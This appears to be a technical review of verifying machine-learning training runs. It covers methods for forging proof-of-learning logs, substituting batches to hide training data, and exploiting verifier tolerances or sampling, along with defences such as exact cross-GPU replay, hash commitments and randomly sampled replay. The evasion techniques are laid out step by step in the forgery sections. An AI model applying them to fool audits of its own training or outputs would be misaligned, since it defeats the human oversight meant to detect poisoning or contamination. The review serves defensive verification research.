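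Some honest runs can't meet the whole list. *SciCheck* objects that researchers often search for the right configuration and training procedure as they go, so a verifier can't always demand a fixed procedure up front. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because its training data doesn't exist until the model is running, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. When whole datasets arrive one after another, they have the prover derive a new seed from each dataset before training on it. A laboratory could similarly commit to each change of settings before the next step. Lowering the learning rate at step 40,000 is normal, but the log should show that the laboratory decided on it by then and not after seeing the final score.

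## Why false training logs passed verification

Soon after Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning, researchers found ways to make false logs that passed its replay check. The attacks exploit different assumptions in the check, so a fix for one often does not stop another.

### Data fitted to made-up checkpoints

If replaying a step produces weights within the tolerance of the recorded ones, the verifier infers that the prover took that step with that data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that this inference fails if the prover can alter the data. A forger with a stolen model and a training set first makes up the intermediate checkpoints, then slightly alters the pixels of some training images until training on them leads close enough to the next checkpoint. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly to make a classifier give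 a wrong answer, and the forger uses the same kind of search to obtain a chosen update.

In the simplest version of the attack, the forger trains briefly from a fresh start, then tries to reach the stolen weights in one update, using a batch fitted for that purpose. This version failed. On CIFAR-10, the forged log had an ℓ2 error of 0.28, where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. An honest log that took about as long to make had an error of 0.033. Fang and colleagues, who include all seven researchers who proposed the original scheme, couldn't get this version to work either. They argue that most updates can't be produced this way because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 continuous components. But a batch of 128 images holds about 393,000 numbers, so for this small network the count alone doesn't prove their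 claim.

The versions that worked require much less of the images. The forger draws starting weights from the declared distribution but arranges them to be close to the stolen weights. The randomness test misses this because it checks which values occur in a layer and ignores their positions. The forger then spaces the other checkpoints so that neighbours differ by less than the tolerance. The images only have to produce an update close to zero, because an unchanged model is already within tolerance of the next checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, a short search reduced the average squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

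Zhang and colleagues forged logs for three image classifiers, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The third classifier was trained on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A forged log can have far fewer steps than the real run, but if it has too few, the checkpoints are too far apart to pass verification, and if it has too many, forging takes longer than training. The table gives the numbers of steps at which a forged log passed and took less time to make than an honest one.

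| Model and dataset | Steps in the honest run | Forged steps, fitting one batch at a time | Forged steps, fitting a whole interval at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

It is unclear how much computation forgery saves. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations per forged step when they fit one batch at a time, compared with one for an honest step. By that count, forging 1,000 steps takes about 40% of the computation of the honest run on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that each round of fitting takes far more computation than the count implies, because it needs the derivative of a gradient. By their figures, the same forgery with ten rounds per step takes nearly twice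 as much computation as honest training, which conflicts with the running times that Zhang and colleagues report. By both estimates, fitting a whole interval at once takes less computation than fitting one batch at a time.

The forger could make the accuracy of the intermediate models rise much as it does in real training, so the verifier couldn't detect the forgery by checking accuracy. The attack also worked when the honest trainer and the forger used parts of CIFAR-10 with no images in common, so the verifier couldn't expose the forger by comparing their datasets.

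Zhang and colleagues concede that a verifier who knew the dataset beforehand could easily detect the altered images. The attack also needs a loose tolerance. For CIFAR-100, they set it to 0.1, a tenth of the distance between independent models, with 100 steps between checkpoints. When Fang and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.01 and the interval to 10 steps, the search for suitable images no longer converged.

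### Updates smaller than the tolerance

Fang and colleagues then found an attack that needs less computation and works with any data, even random data. It exploits the fixed size of the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance for the toy model is 0.001, and a forger wants a log that leads from 0.50 to a stolen weight of 0.48. The forger records 25 moves of 0.0008 each and declares a learning rate so small that a real step would hardly move the weight. When the verifier replays the first interval, it gets 0.5000, and the log's value of 0.4992 is within the tolerance. All 25 intervals pass in this way, although the declared training would hardly move the weight from 0.50.

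The attack passed verification on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with a tolerance of 0.008, even though the verifier replayed every step. The forger has to compute only the checkpoints between the first and the last. Fang and colleagues estimate that each one takes about one forward pass, meaning one run of the model without the gradient calculation. An honest training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. With 100 steps between checkpoints, forging the log therefore takes roughly a three-hundredth of the compute of honest training.

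A smaller fixed tolerance would eventually reject honest provers too. Fang and colleagues prove that for every step there is a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest replays, say 99%. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software. They suggest tying the tolerance to the size of the movement instead:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

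Here g is the recorded movement of the weights over an interval, g′ is the movement in the replay, and α is a constant. In the toy example, the replayed movement is practically zero, so the permitted difference is too, and the log fails verification. With α = 1, this rule stopped all the attacks known at the time. The limit is still loose because it allows an error almost as large as the movement. Fang and colleagues do not settle whether a forger could get around it.

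### Genuine steps where the verifier looks

The original verifier replayed only the Q largest weight updates in each epoch, and a forger could exploit this rule too. Jia and colleagues had foreseen that a forger might supply Q large but genuine updates, and Fang and colleagues built the attack with Q = 5. In each epoch, their forger computed five large genuine updates and filled the rest of the log with interpolated checkpoints that had smaller updates between them, so the verifier replayed only the genuine ones. If the log has a checkpoint for every step, this forger computes 5 real steps per epoch instead of 390.

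Checking a subset of steps verifies the whole log only if a false step anywhere in the log guarantees a false step in the subset. Fang and colleagues call such a subset representative, and nobody knows how to find one smaller than the full log. Choosing steps by the size of their weight change doesn't provide this guarantee, because the size of one step's change doesn't show whether the other steps are valid. Random selection prevents the forger from knowing in advance which steps will be checked, but it gives the verifier only a probability of catching a false step.

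### The missing lower bound on training cost

In all the successful attacks so far, the log contains steps that the declared training would not produce. Even if a verifier could detect every such step, a forger might still find a fully valid log with less computation than training requires. Proof-of-learning is secure in its original sense only if this is impossible.

That is a claim about a lower bound, so a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Such proofs exist for some problems. For example, three cards can lie in six different orders, but two yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most four cases, so any method that sorts the cards by comparing pairs will sometimes need a third comparison.

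Fang and colleagues write the corresponding assumption for training as

E[C(F(D, W))] ≥ E[C(honest log)]

where D is the dataset, W is the stolen set of final weights, F is any algorithm that turns them into a valid log, C is the cost and E is the average over random runs. To prove it, one would have to know how much the final weights help a forger. In simple problems whose loss has a single lowest point, the forger can reach the owner's weights just by training. The loss of a deep network has many low points, with many valid routes to each, and no theory says whether knowing the end point makes a route cheaper to find. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust scheme has to wait for a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

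The researchers' own attempts to produce a valid log with little computation failed. When they trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with different random starts and data orders, the final weights lay about 71 apart in ℓ2 distance, more than the length of the weight vector (55). A forger is therefore very unlikely to reproduce the stolen weights by retraining. They also found that no step on a single training image brought a forger's model closer to the stolen one, at the start or after 200 epochs, which suggests that rearranging the data wouldn't help much. They believe no method that takes little computation exists at present, but they base this on failed attempts rather than a proof.

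The gap also limits what an honest log can prove. A better optimizer might reach equally good weights in a tenth of the steps, so a log of 78,000 steps doesn't prove that the model needed 78,000. This matters a great deal in an ownership dispute, because the log counts as evidence only if it takes a lot of computation to fake. For a reader of an experiment, the greater danger is a log whose steps lead to the published weights but aren't the steps the laboratory took.

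### Whether a record was in the training data

Thudi and colleagues describe forging, in which a trainer produces a false training log by keeping the genuine checkpoints and replacing only the batches that contain an unwanted record. They say this isn't an attack on proof-of-learning as originally designed, because that design assumes a thief who has no log to start from.

The forgery is possible because an update averages over a batch, and the averages of large batches vary little. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, added up over all the weights. Then the average update from b randomly drawn examples misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most

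σ² / (b · ε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two independent batches will therefore usually give updates within 2ε of each other, so either could replace the other in a log with that tolerance. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can replace another in this way approaches 1 as the batches grow.

Thudi and colleagues forged training logs for LeNet5 on the 60,000 images of MNIST. To remove an image from the log, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000, the error was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew all the substitutes from a set of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. If a verifier tolerated errors of that size, a trainer who had used the full dataset could claim to have used only a sixtieth of it.

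Forgery undermines the log as evidence of which records were used in training. Someone who suspects that a company trained on their data can run a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. The company can answer with a forged log that omits the record. The laboratory that fed test questions to its method A could also replace them in the log with harmless text. Thudi and colleagues add that forging makes it hard to attribute a model's faults to particular examples, because other examples could have produced the same updates.

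### How close a forgery has to be

The main reply is that even an error of 10⁻⁶ may be too large to pass. Suliman and colleagues measured the error of honest replays on four networks with up to 5.7 million weights. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it was never above about 10⁻⁶, and for LeNet on MNIST it was about 10⁻⁸. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. This is compatible with the result for growing batches, because that result holds for a fixed tolerance, while Suliman and colleagues assume the verifier sets the tolerance at the level of the noise in honest replays.

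Disputes about a single record are harder for the verifier, because the forger can keep the rest of the batch unchanged. In these tests the forgery error ranged from close to the noise level to almost 100,000 times that level, depending on how well the model had already learned the record. A well-learned record has a small gradient, so another well-learned record can replace it. Early in training, gradients are large and good substitutes are rare. A record usually appears once in every epoch, so the forger has to find a good substitute each time, including in the early epochs. If a model sees each text only once, the verifier has only one chance to notice the substitution.

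The margin also shrinks in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in the training of large models, because honest replay errors were up to 1,000 times larger. Forgeries that replaced one example in a batch of 100 then produced errors within a factor of ten of the honest ones, and some matched them. The evidence that forging is detectable comes from very small networks and is weakest under the conditions closest to large training runs.

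A verifier whose graphics processor is a different type from the trainer's also has to allow for some replay error. For LeNet, Suliman and colleagues found no error when they re-ran the steps on the same type of processor with software settings that fix the order of operations. Between two different types, they found an error of about 10⁻⁶ with the same settings. A verifier who allows for that would also allow an error as large as that of the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues, although those used larger batches.

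*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a particular checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of examples could have produced that training step exactly. The conditions held at every checkpoint in the experiments. In a talk on the work, Baluta proposed using the test in lawsuits by artists who accuse companies of training on their work. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues assume a verifier who has the original random seeds, software and hardware and who treats any replay error as a sign of foul play. Suliman and colleagues object that the original hardware is often unavailable and that the analysis is limited to the forging methods known at the time.

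An exact forgery has to match the gradient for every weight. The toy model has one weight, and so one equation to satisfy, which is why gradients of 0 and 4 could easily replace 1 and 3. A network with a million weights has a million equations. Suliman and colleagues show that in fully connected networks there may still be infinitely many solutions, but many of them contain impossible data, such as pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a permissible solution is computationally infeasible even for very simple models. The definition of forgery in the cryptographic framework *zkUnlearner* (2025) gives the forger more freedom by allowing the substitute batch to differ in size from the original.

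*The Measure of Deception* has a bound for inexact forgeries too. The set of data points that imitate a given update to within ε has a size of at most the order of

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 10, a tolerance 100 times tighter makes the bound 10 billion times smaller. The rarity of substitutes doesn't extend to data that someone has engineered for the purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did with their images.

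### What exact replay and early commitment would repair

Two remedies for different failures recur in this work. One is replaying the training exactly, to the last bit, and the other is committing to the data and its order before training.

| How the forger produces the log | Effect of exact replay | Effect of committing to the data before training |
|---|---|---|
| Fits altered data to made-up checkpoints | Stops the known attacks, because the fitted data would have to give the recorded weights exactly | Stops it, because the forger must choose the data before knowing the target weights |
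| Declares updates smaller than the tolerance | Stops it, because the recorded weights move and the replayed ones don't | None, because any data will do |
| Takes genuine steps only where the verifier looks | None, because nobody replays the false steps | None |
| Replaces batches after training | Stops the known methods, though an exact substitute may exist | Stops it, because the new batches don't match the commitment |
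| Finds a valid log more cheaply than by training | None | Can show who committed first, but not how much work the training took |

A prover who publishes the data hashes only with the finished log can still invent the data before hashing it. The prover should also commit to the training settings in advance, because a learning rate of almost zero is easy to miss among thousands of log entries but would look absurd in a plan published before training.

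Even with the data and settings fixed, a dishonest trainer could push the weights at each step by less than the verifier's tolerance, in a direction that undeclared data would favour, and these pushes might add up over thousands of steps. Exact replay would rule this out for every step the verifier checks. Replaying every step exactly, on data fixed in advance, would leave only one failure in the table, the missing lower bound on computation, but the verifier would need as much computation as the original training.

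## Making a training step repeat exactly on other hardware

Exact replay is a fair test only if an honest training step gives the same bits on the verifier's machine as on the prover's. Ordinary training software doesn't ensure this. Most frameworks have a deterministic mode, which makes a computation give the same result every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which requires the same bits on different hardware too. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type gave the same model every time, but the models from different types didn't match.

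### Why different chips give different bits

A computer can store only some numbers exactly, so it rounds the result of nearly every operation to the nearest number its format can hold. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

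65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 should give −65,503, but FP16 can hold only multiples of 32 at that size, so the computer rounds the result back to −65,504.

A training step is mostly matrix multiplication, and each number in the product of two matrices is a long sum. A GPU splits the sum among many parallel units, and different GPUs split it differently. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs, an A100 gave the correct answer of 0.0020 and an L40S gave 0. After such a difference, the next training step starts from slightly different weights, and the runs diverge over thousands of steps.

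Spreading the work over more chips of the same type also changes the order. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format on one GPU for 40 steps and then continued on four. At the next step, the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run, and the difference later reached 4.2%.

Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes. A chip can compute a × b + c in one fused operation that rounds once, or in two operations that each round. With three-digit decimals, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the chip rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02. Chips also handle very small numbers, called subnormals, differently. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero because computing with them is slow, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

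The same random seed may produce different random numbers on different hardware, because each manufacturer has its own generator and a GPU splits the work of generating numbers among its parallel units. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical numbers from the same seed when generating up to 40,960 at once, but one of the older types began to differ from the rest at 40,961.

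The order of the training data can also change with the hardware. An ordinary data loader divides examples according to the number of GPUs, so an auditor with one GPU would train on different batches from a laboratory with 48.

### Recording the trainer's rounding decisions

Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of a number, and Srivastava and colleagues use this to remove them. Their method has four steps:

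1. The trainer computes in a higher precision than the final model needs, for example with 64 bits per number instead of 32.
2. After each layer, in both the forward and backward passes, the trainer rounds the results to the lower precision. This removes most of the differences.
3. The trainer logs the direction of rounding for results that another GPU might round the other way.
4. The auditor repeats the training with the same data and seed, and follows the logged direction wherever the auditor's own result would round differently.

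Rounding without a log fails for numbers near a midpoint. Suppose both parties round to two decimals. The trainer's GPU gives 0.48501, which rounds up to 0.49, while the auditor's gives 0.48499, which would round down to 0.48. The trainer logs "up", so the auditor also rounds to 0.49. But following a logged direction for every number would create new errors. If the trainer has 0.47999 and the auditor has 0.48001, both should get 0.48, but an auditor told to round up would get 0.49. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when a result is already close to its rounded value.

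Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. For every pair of the three GPU types, the runs ended with identical weights. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones, so the compressed log took up about 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. With rounding and logging, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues also list the added latency of higher precision as a limitation.

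The log lets a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU influence the resulting model. If n results lie near a rounding midpoint, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ sets of rounding decisions and keep the best model. Srivastava and colleagues think this freedom is too small to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work. In their measurements, models trained on different GPU types were 1.1 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in different orders. This freedom also gives a trainer who wants a high benchmark score another way to certify only the best of many runs.

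### Fixing the order of operations

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the digits the trainer rounds away. They also object to the size of the log, which they give as 18 MB per step for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. But Srivastava and colleagues measured that figure on the 117-million-parameter version, so the log for a larger model would probably be larger.

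Their own solution is RepOps, a library that performs the operations in the same order on every device. In a matrix multiplication, the device can compute the entries of the product in parallel and in any order, because they don't affect one another, but it adds up the terms within each entry one at a time in a fixed order. On every device, the version of RepOps used for Open-1B also rounds a × b before adding c, replaces subnormals with zero, and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Donaghy and colleagues describe the general rule as making every device behave like the least capable one.

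Fixed-order sums leave some of a GPU's parallel units idle. With the library, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer than with ordinary software on an A100, and 374% longer on a T4, a GPU with less memory. In 2025 the library worked on only one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit precision. Arun and colleagues chose that precision because it has the most widely followed rounding standard across chips.

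In narrower formats, fixing the order of addition isn't enough. Rhyner and colleagues explain that chips from different manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently, so they can add the same numbers in the same order and still get different bits. Their system, CertiSum, makes the sums exact, so their order doesn't matter. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format whose numbers have so few digits that the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can usually hold every partial sum without rounding. CertiSum checks this with a quick upper bound and recomputes exactly any sum that fails.

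Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum, which computes sums exactly, to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps separately on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and got identical weights and optimizer states. With the manufacturers' own software, the losses on the two chips differed from the first step onward, by as much as 20% when the training data was source code. On AMD GPUs with larger inputs, CertiSum made each step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than the same 4-bit training without exact sums.

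### Finding the first step in dispute

When honest parties always get the same bits, a third party can settle a dispute over a training run with little computation. In optimistic verification, the client accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor who has repeated the training challenges it. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and auditor each hash their weights at regular checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each higher hash is computed from two hashes below it, up to a single root. If the roots match, so do all the checkpoints. Otherwise, the parties use binary search to find the first checkpoint that differs.

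Suppose the parties have a hash for every step of an 80,957-step run, the length of the Open-1B run. They agree on the state at step 0 and disagree at step 80,957, so they compare their hashes for step 40,478. If the hashes match, they search the second half of the run next, and otherwise they search the first half. Each comparison halves the range, and 80,957 is between 2¹⁶ and 2¹⁷, so they need at most 17 rounds to find a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. A judge then re-runs only that step.

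In Arun and colleagues' method, the trainers exchange more hashes in fewer rounds. Hashing a large model after every step is slow (about 15 seconds for 8 billion parameters in their test), so each trainer records perhaps 100 checkpoints for the whole run. The referee finds the first interval on which the trainers disagree, and the trainers re-run only that interval with finer checkpoints. With 100 intervals per round, three rounds are enough for 80,957 steps, because 100³ is 1,000,000. The trainers repeat about 1% of the training, but the saved checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes. The search then narrows the disputed step to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which the referee can check with about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

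If two trainers both give wrong results, the referee rejects one and accepts the other, so the client needs at least one of them to be honest. The search also requires running the training twice, because an auditor who hasn't repeated the run has no hashes to compare.

On ordinary software, the search would stop at the first harmless rounding difference. *TAO* (2025) keeps the search but gives each operation its own error tolerance. If the provable tolerance is too loose to settle a dispute, a committee votes using thresholds based on measured errors. This avoids the overhead of reproducible arithmetic but again leaves open how much a forger can hide within a tolerance.

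### Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps for the complete training run of Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 27.8 days of computing on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with the training data, the training code and a program that replays steps on a single consumer device. The program supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

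The replay requires the auditor's device to process the same data as the cluster. The random seed and the dataset determine a single sequence of text windows, regardless of the number of GPUs. In a cluster of 48, each GPU takes every 48th window. The auditor's device goes through each GPU's windows in turn, computes the gradients and adds them in the same order as the cluster did. It then updates the weights, and the auditor compares the hash of the result with the published one.

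A step in the main phase of training covers 4.7 million tokens. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. An auditor checking a step between two checkpoints has to start from the earlier one and replay up to 100 steps, which could take about a day on one H100 and would take longer on consumer devices.

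Donaghy and colleagues write that the final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared. That holds only after auditors have replayed every step, since any step they skipped could contain poisoned data. Donaghy's team compared hashes whenever they restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint, but they used 48 GPUs throughout, so these comparisons tested determinism more than reproducibility. Rhyner and colleagues add that Donaghy's team claims exact replay on any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number.

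*Open-1B* has nine authors, all of whom work for Gensyn, and five of them also worked on *Verde*. Srivastava and colleagues describe Gensyn as a service that seeks to build a network of untrusted GPUs for machine learning. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that customers can check work done on strangers' computers. RepOps is also proprietary, so an audit of Gensyn's run depends on Gensyn's own software. Reproducing the same hashes with an independent library would be stronger evidence.

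### What it cost to make the run checkable

On one machine with eight GPUs, ordinary PyTorch processed 6.8 times as many tokens per second as the Open-1B software. On six machines the ratio fell to 5.2, because the slow network between the machines limited PyTorch more. Both ratios exclude hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step. With hashing on, as in the real run, the Open-1B software processed 169,400 tokens per second on six machines, while PyTorch processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many.

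The PyTorch comparison run used the 16-bit format bfloat16 (bf16). A reproducible bf16 version of Open-1B would have been 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues did most of the matrix multiplications in int8, which represents numbers as 8-bit integers.

The new format then required changes to the model. In one earlier attempt, the int8 attention code produced gradients of zero for some of the weights, and a learned parameter kept growing to compensate. Donaghy and colleagues corrected the code and removed the parameter. In another attempt, the learned scales that convert weights to integers drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights, so the team had the program recompute the scales from the weights at every step. They avoided the standard remedy for such instability, rounding up or down at random, because exact replay would then have required a reproducible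 random generator inside the optimizer.

After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's training loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the bf16 run's, which used the same architecture, recipe and data order. Loss in nats is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so Open-1B's probability was typically about 18% lower. For scale, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same amount, from 2.78 to 2.58, between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. The two runs differed in both number format and software library, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to int8. A reproducible bf16 run could separate the two causes, but it would have taken about 1.6 times as long as the int8 run.

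If a laboratory uses the Open-1B software to certify that method A beats method B, the certificate covers a comparison in int8, but a reader who trains in bf16 wants to know which method is better in bf16. If A relies on small weight adjustments that int8 rounds away, B could win the certified comparison even though A is better in bf16. The slowdown also limits the size of the experiment. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and Open-1B's average benchmark score was lower (25.4 against 31.9). A method that helps at 400 billion tokens may not help at 4 trillion.

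The laboratory could also run the comparison once in bf16 without a certificate and publish both results. If A wins by a similar margin in both, the change of format probably didn't decide the outcome.

Other systems change the training less, or slow it down less, but their developers have tested them on much smaller computations. Each time in the table is relative to that method's own baseline, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

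| Method | Change to the training | Time per step | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Higher precision, with rounding after each layer | 1.2–1.4 times | Full training of ResNet-50 and fine-tuning of GPT-2 |
| RepOps in 2025 (Arun and colleagues) | Fixed order of operations, 32-bit numbers | 1.67 times | Speed test of a 1-billion-parameter model on one A100 |
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | Fixed order of operations, mostly int8 | 5.2–6.8 times | 80,957 steps with 1.61 billion parameters |
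| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Exact sums, 4-bit numbers | 1.12–1.61 times | 200 steps with 8 billion parameters |
| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | None | Almost unchanged | Single matrix multiplications |

CertiSum was faster than ordinary bf16 training in most of the tests with larger inputs, but anyone who cares about bf16 would face the same problem as with int8. *ReplayAudit* provides the best evidence that exact replay need not make the model worse. Its deterministic fine-tuning runs, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, replayed bit for bit in all 2,100 steps tested. In the comparison with ordinary bf16, accuracy differed by no more than 0.011 percentage points. However, the runs lasted only 300 steps, and small differences have far more time to build up in a run as long as Open-1B's.

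Badash and colleagues make the auditor's computer imitate the GPU instead of changing the original training. They fed chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips to work out the order, precision and rounding of the additions inside them, then wrote a program that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The program matched the GPUs' products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices bit for bit in every test. The auditor has to know which GPU the trainer used, and the training software still has to fix the order in which it combines results outside the chip's multiplication units.

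Some developers already impose such an order for their own purposes. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. If imitation worked for whole training steps as well as single multiplications, a laboratory with a similar system could certify its usual training run without changing it.

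## How many steps to replay: detection rates and their limits

If the verifier's machine can reproduce a training step exactly, one replay shows whether that step is genuine. Replaying every step takes as much computation as the original training, so most verifiers replay only a sample.

### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a replay always exposes a false step. A single false step then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the record contains k false steps, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

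P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the verifier has a 1% chance of catching a single false step. The chance of catching at least one is 63% for 100 false steps, 92% for 250 and 95% for 300, and one catch is enough to reject the record. The same formula applies to schemes that prove a random sample of the computations behind a model's output.

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. A verifier who replays 1% of the steps has the same chance of catching 100 false steps in a run of 1,000 steps as in a run of a million, but replays about 10 steps in the short run and 10,000 in the long one. With a fixed number of replays, the verifier's chances fall as runs get longer. *ReplayAudit* gives the exact formula for s replays in a run of N steps:

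P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from n. Ten replays in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of hitting a single false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

Only steps that break the declared procedure count towards k. Suppose a laboratory secretly trains its model on test questions at step 40,000 and follows the procedure exactly at every other step. Each later step correctly updates the contaminated weights, so it passes a replay. k is therefore 1, even though the contamination affects the rest of the run.

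The formula also assumes that the prover can't try again after failing. With 100 false steps and p = 1%, a prover who could discard failed runs would need fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. They add that retrying would be impractical because it would take 100 full training runs on average. By the formula, the average is 100 only when the record has about 460 false steps. With one false step, the first attempt will almost always pass.

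### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses, the system Liu and Sharma built, replays steps on the trainer's own machine right after the steps run. The machine can still rebuild the previous state at that point, so a replay doesn't have to start from an old checkpoint. Using the same hardware also avoids the rounding differences between chips.

A recording program runs alongside the training code and does the following at each step:

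1. It takes the record's fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update.
2. It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record to get a pseudorandom number, which decides whether to replay the step. The trainer has already committed to the result, so it can't cheat only on the steps that escape a replay.
3. If the number calls for a replay, it repeats the declared update from the old state. It compares the weights' fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
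4. It signs the record and moves on to a new signing key.

The verifier later checks the signatures, the links between records and the results of the replays, but doesn't re-run any training.

Fingerprinting all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program first shrinks them with a low-rank projection. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the product. For example, if a row holds the weights 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, and the fixed matrix is the single column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the product is 0.367. Changing any one weight changes the product. A cheater has to alter at least two weights to keep it the same, for example by raising the first by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.1. With l columns, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. The more weights the cheater alters, the more likely a replay's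 randomly chosen weight is to be one of them.

The verifier can apply the same projection to the published model and look for the result in the chain, to check that the published weights are the ones the program recorded.

To support queries about the data, the program stores a short hash of every passage of a fixed length in each batch. To check whether the run used a certain text, a verifier hashes the text's passages and looks for those hashes in the record. If there is no match, the declared batches don't contain that wording, though they may contain a paraphrase. A trainer could also hide text inside the training program, so the system measures the size of the compiled program. A whole dataset would make it conspicuously large, but a thousand test questions would add less than a megabyte.

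Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of the steps. On two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The Open-1B software slows training far more, but it lets anyone replay a step on their own device.

Detection was tested by replacing, adding or removing training sequences at random throughout a run. The detection rates matched the theory almost exactly, and the system caught nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' memorization tests detected less of the tampering. Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's system, which saves checkpoints and replays a sample of them, was much slower.

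Liu and Sharma also attacked their own projection. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters and adjusted its weights to change its output on chosen texts, while trying to leave both the projection and the output on ordinary training text unchanged. They found no adjustment that both changed the output meaningfully and escaped detection.

### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

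The trainer controls the machine that runs the recording program, and could try to alter the program or steal its signing keys. The security proofs assume a cryptographically secure safeguard against this, such as a virtual machine that produces a proof of everything it runs. Liu and Sharma measured the factor of 1.19 on a version that relies on an obfuscated program instead, so its security depends on the trainer failing to break the obfuscation. That version also shares a Python process with the trainer's own code, and they describe their protection against interference there as "best-effort".

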